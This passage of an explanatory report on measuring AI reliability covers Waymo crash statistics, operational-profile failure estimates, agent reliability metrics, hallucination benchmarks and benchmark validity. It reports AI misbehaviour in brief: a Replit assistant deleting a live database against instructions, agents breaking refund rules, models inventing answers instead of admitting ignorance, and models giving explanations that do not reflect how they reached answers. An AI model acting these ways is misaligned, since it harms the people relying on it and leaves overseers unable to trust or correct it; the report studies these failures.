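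The 68% reduction also holds up under two other checks. Waymo's miles are distributed across the cities differently from human miles, but applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, a reduction of 67%. If Waymo's crashes clustered as much as its disengagements did, the interval would widen to about 55–77%, still far from zero.

Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to recent cars with modern driver assistance.

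The benefit varies by type of crash. According to Waymo, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. In the IIHS data, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car in 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes between two vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found only three reportable crashes with cyclists. That gives a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval, from 0.38 to 3.69, is too wide to support any conclusion.

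### Objections to the comparison

The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet can crash less often than average and still drive worse than an attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept this and write that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a deployment safe. The average is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace typical human driving.

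Some of the reduction in injuries is due to taxis driving empty, with nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes, 31 were empty. Waymo replies that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not the taxi has passengers.

Road types are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. This suggests that its cars drive more on slow streets, but nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups.

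Self-driving cars can appear safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on which drivers they are compared with. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans puts Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service, but Changing Lanes objects that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case consists of three crashes, chance alone gives the ratio an interval from about 0.3 to 4.4, so Waymo's underlying rate could be much lower or much higher than that of the ride-hail drivers.

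All these rates concern one company because only Waymo publishes enough mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't measure how often each company's cars crash. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

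### New software and new roads

A failure rate describes the version of the system that was tested, and developers keep changing the system. Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that developers must document each change and retest whatever it affects. Retraining can alter every weight in a network. A team may have good reasons to expect the retrained network to be at least as safe as the old one, but it has to argue for this separately, because the old network's mileage does not show it.

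Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few per release for statistical tests. It says that recent releases account for most of the total and that it evaluates each new release separately before deployment. The pooled figures show how the service has performed so far, but they could conceal a release that was worse than its predecessors.

How soon anyone could notice that a release is worse depends on how common the measured outcome is. Suppose a release drives 10 million miles before the next one replaces it. At Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, so a release that had lost its advantage over them would be noticeable. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have only 0.2 involvements in fatal crashes, so a release could have several times the human rate and still have none.

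Evidence about a self-driving car's failure rate can become invalid when its surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked this to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

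The low crash rates come only from surface streets, so the order does not contradict them. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and the company's website excludes freeways because it has too few miles there. Waymo's evidence therefore did not cover freeway construction zones. It also does not cover snow, which Waymo says is rare in the cities where it operates.

### Estimating reliability from the operational profile

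If only the mix of conditions changes, developers may be able to update a failure rate without starting again. Bensalem and colleagues define a classifier's failure probability as

Σ Op(x) × 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)]

The sum, taken over all possible inputs x, is the probability of failure on a random demand. Op(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise.

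Invented figures for the pedestrian detector show how such an update works:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Misses under these conditions | Contribution to overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Dusk or night | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Snow | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.37% |

If the company moves to a city where snow accounts for 20% of encounters and clear daylight for 72%, the overall failure rate rises to 2.15%, nearly six times the previous rate. The developers can calculate this before the move if snow there is like the snow in their tests. They can also run many tests in snow, rather than wait for it to appear in a random sample, and then weight the results by snow's actual share of encounters.

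Zhao, Huang and colleagues apply the idea on a much finer scale in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). They divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same label, so one labelled example gives the correct label for the whole cell. For each cell, they estimate the share that the network misclassifies and use data from operation to estimate how often inputs fall there. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products to get the overall failure probability, allowing for uncertainty in both estimates.

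This approach corrects two weaknesses of local robustness as a criterion. It counts a network as failing in a cell of the input space if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout that cell, and it weights fragility by how often the system meets such inputs.

The profile is hard to determine. For photographs, nobody can list all the cells, so developers have to sample them and estimate their probabilities with a simplified model of the scenes the camera records. Errors in that model matter most for rare scenes, where there are few data to correct them. If cells without a labelled example account for 1% of the inputs met in use, the test data also cannot rule out a failure probability of 1%, however well the network performs on the other cells.

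## Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety: measuring AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a booking, based partly on the results of earlier actions. Nobody has a failure rate for agents comparable to crashes per mile, because developers rarely publish how many tasks their agents attempt in use. Developers mostly report accuracy, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes in a single run.

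Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that accuracy leaves out much of what engineers expect from a reliable system. They surveyed safety practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and found four recurring concerns:

- consistency: whether the system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions;
- robustness: whether it keeps working when conditions change;
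- predictability: whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- safety: how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Their use of "reliability" is broader than the classical engineering definition, which they say requires an agreed notion of failure, an operational profile and stated operating conditions. They say that agents so far have none of these.

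### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always completes the same 80% and always fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any given task. A company can find out which tasks the predictable agent fails and give those to its staff, but the other agent may fail at any task.

Outcome consistency distinguishes the two. If an agent succeeds in a share p_t of its runs on task t, and there are T tasks, then

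outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly.

| Measure | Same 80% of tasks every time | Every task with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 80% | 33% |

The figure of 0.36 assumes a very large number of runs. With only five runs, the results often agree by chance, and the second agent would score about 0.49 on average.

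An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. All-of-k success, the share of tasks that an agent completes in every one of k runs, is 0 for an agent that always fails. For an agent that sometimes fails, it falls quickly as k rises. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run of a task has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Benchmark reports sometimes give success in at least one of k runs instead, which makes the erratic agent in the table look almost perfect.

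Real agents tend to fall between the two in the table. Future AGI, a vendor's blog, quotes results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on the airline tasks of tau-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The agent completed 46.0% of tasks in a single run and 22.5% in all of four runs. If every task had a 46% chance of success on each run, the agent would have completed only about 4.5% of tasks in all four. It must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently, rarely or never on others.

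Pan and colleagues recommend all-of-k reporting and also recommend counting a run as a success only if it leaves the right records behind and has no side effects. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines all-of-k success with altered tasks and injected infrastructure failures.

### The other eleven metrics

Three more metrics measure consistency. Two compare the actions an agent takes in different runs of the same task. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. If an agent searches, reads and calculates in one run but searches, calculates and reads in the next, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The order scores 0.33 because two of the three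 actions must be substituted. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, a page on the project's website, both metrics compare only successful runs. The third metric, resource consistency, measures how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs.

Robustness metrics compare accuracy before and after a change:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy. The changes are faults in the agent's tools, new data formats, and rewordings of the task. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9. Behaviour can change substantially without affecting this ratio. For example, an agent still scores 1 if a rewording makes it fail 20 tasks it had passed and pass 20 it had failed.

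For predictability, the agent states its confidence c in each result, from 0 to 1, and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues sort results into ten bands of confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in band b − mean confidence in band b|

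where n_b of the N results fall in band b. Discrimination is the AUC that Wu and Zhang reported for their face classifier, here applied to whether successes had higher confidence than failures. A score of 0.5 is chance. The third metric is based on the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated confidence:

Brier metric = 1 − (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, so its confidence does not help anyone decide which results to check. Another agent with the same accuracy states 95% whenever it has succeeded and 60% whenever it has failed. Its calibration is 0.84, but its discrimination is 1, and a user who checks every result below 90% will catch every failure. The second agent scores higher on the Brier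 metric, with 0.93 compared to 0.84 for the first.

The last two metrics concern safety. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. Harm severity covers only the tasks with violations, and a higher score means milder ones. Together they give

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Pan and colleagues use the same product as a simple measure of risk.

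### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165-question validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions may require web browsing, file handling and code. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one. They also used 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. An agent passes a task if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

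Every agent attempted each task five times. It also received five rewordings of each task, which the older model GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, a program made tools fail or changed their formats, for example by replacing "14:00:00" with "2:00 PM". After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious the errors were.

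Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, gives these averages over the two benchmarks. The least accurate agent used Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024.

| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (16.7% accurate) | Most accurate agent (80.0%) | Range for all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.78 |
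| Resource consistency | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier metric | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39–0.88 |

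**Consistency.** Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others. They chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents that answered 68% to 79% correctly. No agent had a higher consistency score, but Claude 3 Haiku's mostly reflected repeated failure on the same questions.

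Four readers reported an error in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. The formula gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, so the score was the share of tasks with unanimous outcomes. That share is still informative. In a March 2026 version of Princeton's *Benchmark* page for tau-bench, which still uses the old formula, one agent was 78.5% accurate but had unanimous outcomes on only 13 of the 26 tasks, so it succeeded in all five runs on at most half of them.

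**Robustness.** Most agents handled faults and new formats well, but they varied more in how well they handled rewording, especially on GAIA. Rewording a research question may lead an agent to run different searches, while a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few possible actions.

The fault scores are weak evidence, however. The testing program made 20% of tool calls fail, then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. In a task with ten calls, the agent would have an 81% chance of receiving no faults.

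**Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, and the most accurate agent scored no better on discrimination than Claude 3 Haiku. The tau-bench figures are imprecise because a good agent fails so few of the 26 tasks. With 21 successes and 5 failures, an agent whose confidence was random could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

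**Safety.** Newer agents broke fewer rules. The most common violation on tau-bench was a financial error, such as refunding the wrong amount. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a compliance of 0.36 on tau-bench tasks, meaning the agent broke at least one rule in 64% of them. The best agents broke so few rules that their severity scores may depend on one or two cases.

The same model can be more consistent on one of the two benchmarks than on the other. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on tau-bench. As of late November 2026, the dashboard included no models newer than those in the paper, so it had no consistency scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

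### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. They base this on an overall score, the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. The score ranged from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%.

Robustness was already close to 1 for most agents, so a third of the reliability score had little room to rise. The gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability is smaller when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and the most accurate agent, the failure rate fell by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, and the shortfall in overall reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

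Accuracy and overall reliability on the dashboard have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, although Rabanser and colleagues also describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. The metrics are independent in the sense that an agent that can do only 10% of tasks would have a perfect overall score if it always did the same ones in the same way and knew which they were. About three-quarters of the rise in the overall score with accuracy comes from the Brier metric. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident has a Brier metric equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent becomes more "predictable" simply by failing less often.

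The weights also obscure the difference in outcome consistency between the two agents, which are both 80% accurate. Outcome consistency makes up one-third of the consistency score, which makes up one-third of the total, so lowering outcome consistency from 1 to 0.36 reduces overall reliability by only 0.07. A company choosing an agent to handle refunds should therefore look at outcome consistency and discrimination separately, as Rabanser and colleagues also advise.

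In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. They point out that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress is not necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they could not pick the ones that supported their conclusion.

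### Would a sufficiently capable agent be reliable anyway?

In the paper's appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that measuring reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that point and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing as agents improve.

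Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with an average success rate p scores at least (2p − 1)². At 99%, the score must be at least 0.96, which leaves little variation to measure. At 80%, it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, and at 50%, anywhere from 0 to 1. Two agents on the dashboard with accuracy of about 50% scored 0.55 and 0.67. The objection therefore holds for tasks that agents have nearly mastered, but not for most of the tasks in the study.

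Even 99% accuracy may not be enough for work that nobody checks. An agent that handles 100 requests a day at that rate has only a 37% chance of getting through a day without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues think unpredictability stops mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. That range is their judgement, not an experimental result, and the right threshold depends on how serious a failure would be.

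The other objection is that people do not always want consistency. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Different routes to the same answer can also be an advantage, since an agent that knows only one route may get stuck when a website is down. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights of the dimensions or leave out those that do not suit their purpose.

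This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for ranking agents by a single score. A change in the order of actions may be a defect for a company that must explain every refund to an auditor, but it would not matter to a researcher who only wants the right answer. The metrics describe behaviour, and people still have to decide which behaviour their use requires, just as they had to specify a braking distance before anyone could test the pedestrian detector.

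### Stated confidence and AI judges

The predictability results rely on agents' self-assessments. Rabanser and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that users of commercial models generally can't inspect the models' internal calculations, and that training a separate predictor requires labelled data for each model. They call self-assessment the only method available to such users, but a user can also run the task several times and treat agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence. This takes more compute but requires no access to the model's internals.

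The results are also limited because the agent is asked for its confidence after it has finished, when it may already have cancelled a flight. A good score means that staff could find the bad cancellations afterwards, but it doesn't show that the agent would have hesitated before making them.

The use of GPT-4o to reword tasks is a further weakness. The rewordings were supposed to preserve meaning, but one published example turns a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into a question that names Paris, which does part of the task for the agent. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder, and some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from such changes.

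GPT-4o scored the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions labelled scores from 6 to 8 "high", a range that covered problems such as exposing personal data. The researchers then counted those scores as medium, which halved their weight in the safety formula. They acknowledge that AI judges may also be unreliable and plan to check the safety results against human judgements.

They keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. The safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that causes a disaster in 1% of tasks and is otherwise harmless scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. On this scale, a deleted database counts as only four times as bad as a low-severity violation. Where disasters are possible, a separate limit on the rate of high-severity violations would be more useful,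 though showing that an agent meets it would take far more than 26 tasks.

The handling of randomness is another limitation. Where they could, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. Models that reason at length before answering kept their default settings, so they were not compared with the other models under entirely the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues note that users who need a higher temperature for the best accuracy may find the models less reliable than the study did.

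### Guessing when the answer is unknown

On GAIA, an agent that answers "I don't know" fails just like one that invents an answer. Princeton's *Insights* page mentions OpenAI's argument that models keep making things up because evaluations reward guessing.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the results. In the test's index, a correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a refusal counts as zero, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. If a model has probability q of being right, a guess is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when q is above 50%. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, it does so whenever q is above zero. In medicine or finance, the threshold should often be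 higher. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

GPT-5.5 led the test for accuracy in 2026, with 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate at the time, 17%, meaning it guessed wrongly on about one in six of the questions it did not get right.

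A model can achieve a low rate without being knowledgeable, by declining nearly every question it can't answer. In later results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, close to the top of the index, because it answered 67% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered 24% of the questions incorrectly, and therefore that it guessed on about 73% of those it did not get right.

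Users also need to know a model's accuracy to work out how often they will see a wrong answer. With a hallucination rate of 60%, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly is wrong on 18% of all questions, and one that answers 40% correctly is wrong on 36%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparisons over time require care. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch article, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The test measures knowledge stored in the model, but an agent with web search could look up many of the answers, so it may invent answers at a quite different rate in use.

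Pan and colleagues argue that an agent which notices that its reasoning is incomplete, and stops or asks a person for help, has behaved reliably and should be credited with a success rather than a neutral score. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong, while another completes 75, hands 20 to staff and gets 5 wrong. The first has higher accuracy, but the second makes a quarter as many mistakes. Pan and colleagues would credit the second with 95 successes, provided that it was right to ask for help each time. Without that condition, an agent that handed over every task would be rated perfectly reliable despite completing none. An evaluation should therefore report both how many tasks the agent completed by itself and how many it got wrong.

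### Recovery and sound reasoning

Pan and colleagues adopt the same four dimensions and add two for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability concerns whether people or software can detect a failure, stop it and undo its effects, and how long this takes. Governability concerns whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time.

Recoverability can reverse a ranking of agents based on failure rates. Suppose one agent makes a wrong booking in 2% of tasks, but software detects and reverses 95% of these errors, so lasting errors occur in 0.1% of tasks. Another agent makes a wrong booking in only 0.5% of tasks, but nobody can undo its mistakes, so it leaves five times as many lasting errors.

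Rabanser and colleagues discuss an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They say that tests of harm severity and robustness to rewording could have revealed the weakness before release. This is plausible, but they did not run those tests on the assistant. Assessing recoverability would also mean asking whether the company had a backup and why the assistant had permission to delete the database.

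Rabanser and colleagues leave maintainability and availability out of their framework because these depend on the surrounding infrastructure. That makes sense for comparing models, but Pan and colleagues' list is better for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, because the company needs to evaluate the whole system, including its permissions and backups.

Pan and colleagues also want reliability to cover reasoning. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper defines the reliability of reasoning as the probability that, under stated conditions, these steps are sound, rest on checked sources, take account of the task's constraints and do not contradict one another across runs. A correct answer after an invalid step counts as a failure. For example, an agent might misread the fare rules, then make an arithmetic mistake that cancels out the first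 error, and so refund the right amount. Its next refund will probably be wrong. Manganini would call this a justification error, as when a classifier recognises a wolf by the snow behind it.

The main difficulty is that the model may not have reached its answer through the steps it wrote down. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make up a fluent explanation afterwards, and say that even a check of whether the steps determined the conclusion should not serve as a certificate. Some steps are easier to verify. The log shows whether an agent opened the fare rules before issuing a refund, and a program can recalculate the amount. Such checks can catch an unsupported step before the agent acts on it, even if they reveal little about the model's internal process.

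There is little evidence for these additions. Pan and colleagues say that most recent studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed, and that public registries of agent incidents can't provide failure rates because they don't record how much the agents were used. Pan and colleagues propose logging each failure together with the number of tool calls or hours of work, the software version, the agent's permissions and whether the repair succeeded. With such records, engineers could calculate an agent's failure rate as they do for cars, and check whether changing the agent had lowered it.

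## What a benchmark score shows: construct validity and behaviour in use

Until developers keep such records, people who want to know what an AI agent can do mostly have to rely on benchmark scores. Suppose an airline is considering an agent that completed 85 of 100 tasks on a customer-service benchmark. Several assumptions must hold for this score to support the conclusion that the agent can handle about 85% of the airline's customer requests.

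Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write such an inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the assumptions and I is the conclusion. They sort the assumptions into types of validity, a method that comes from psychological testing. For the airline, the steps might look like this:

| Conclusion | Validity needed | Assumptions | How the step could fail |
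|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would complete about 85% of new tasks from the same source | Internal | The tasks are a large enough random sample, and nobody used them to develop the agent | The agent's training data included the tasks |
| It would score about 85% on other customer-service benchmarks | External | Performance is stable across similar tasks, data and scoring methods | Different booking software confuses the agent |
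| It can do about 85% of customer-service work | Content | The tasks and the scoring represent that work | The answer key is wrong, or no task involves an angry customer |
| It would be as useful to the airline as the score suggests | Consequential | The scoring reflects what errors cost, and the test resembles the conditions of use | One wrong refund costs more than ten correct answers save |

Only the first step is ordinary statistics. If its assumptions hold, 85 successes in 100 tasks leave an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way. Adding more tasks of the same kind would reduce that uncertainty but would not help with the other steps, which depend on what the tasks contain and how the airline works.

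### Validity in psychological testing

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. Suppose the airline also sets a written test for human applicants. The test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the job. A test with forty questions about baggage fees and none about cancelled flights would lack content validity.

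The test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an accepted independent measure, such as how many customers' problems each employee solves. This is called predictive validity if the independent measure is taken later than the test, and concurrent validity if both are taken at the same time.

Often there is no validated criterion to compare scores with, and in those cases *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) uses construct validity instead of concurrent validity. Evidence for construct validity is indirect. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a test of patience correlated more strongly with reading speed than with another test of patience, the test would probably be measuring reading speed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks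 to 56 AI benchmarks.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that people should validate the inferences they draw from a score, not the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree and use a four-step procedure: state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a "claim-centred framework" for general-purpose AI systems, which Freiesleben and Zezulka consider closely related to their own. Both approaches start from the claim, so the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

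ImageNet shows how the procedure works. Researchers wanted to conclude that a network's error rate on this collection of photographs was its error rate at classifying images in general. But 120 of the 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, and each picture has only one official label, although about a fifth could reasonably have several. The usual scoring method also counts an answer as correct if the official label is among the network's five predictions. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the predictions "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" are therefore scored as correct, while predictions that include two other kinds of schnauzer and the street sign behind the dog are scored as wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the broad conclusion and accept a narrower one about how networks rank.

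Developers often make content validity hard to judge by not saying what they want to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a broad concept, a precise version of it, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. If the airline's managers haven't decided whether "good service" includes refusing a refund that the policy forbids, they can't tell whether a benchmark measures good service.

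### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

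One expert coded each paper, recording the phenomenon to be measured, the task, the scoring metric and the claims made. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the correct answer exactly.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
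| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose tasks only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8% of cases, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. A contested definition is not necessarily a mistake. People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, but stating one definition at least lets readers know what the score refers to.

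The lack of statistics is harder to excuse. Suppose two agents would complete 80% and 75% of all possible tasks. On a 50-task benchmark, if their results are independent, the worse agent will get the higher score about a quarter of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take nearly 400 tasks.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the phenomenon, and measure its components separately.
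- Control for other abilities that affect the score. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required a structured output format, which can itself be difficult for a model.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range. Questions from an exam that bans calculators use convenient numbers, so they do not show how a model copes with larger ones.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Prepare for test questions to leak into training data.
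- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
- Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but recommend more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of general "logical reasoning".

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It measures what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be a good measure even if its creators never explained why, though its users then have to find out themselves.

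### Wrong answers in tau-bench

Few users check a benchmark's answer key, so they can miss errors in it. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked all of tau-bench's airline tasks by hand and found keys that contradicted the airline's own policy. In one task, a customer's flight is delayed. The policy allows the agent to issue a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation, which this customer does not want. The key still requires a $150 certificate, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

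Other tasks were too vague. A simulated shopper might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the benchmark accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues found such gaps in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones. They estimated that the errors limited airline scores to roughly 70%.

Rabanser and colleagues reported results without the 24 faulty airline tasks, but Princeton's dashboard also gives results for all 50. For each set of tasks, the table gives the range over the 13 agents listed, with the average in brackets.

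| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks without known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.3–58.8% (44%) | 32.1–83.1% (62%) |
| Calibration | 0.29–0.74 (0.54) | 0.39–0.93 (0.68) |
| Share of tasks with the same outcome in every run | 0.38–0.72 (0.52) | 0.31–0.77 (0.52) |
| Robustness | 0.88–0.98 (0.95) | 0.85–0.99 (0.94) |

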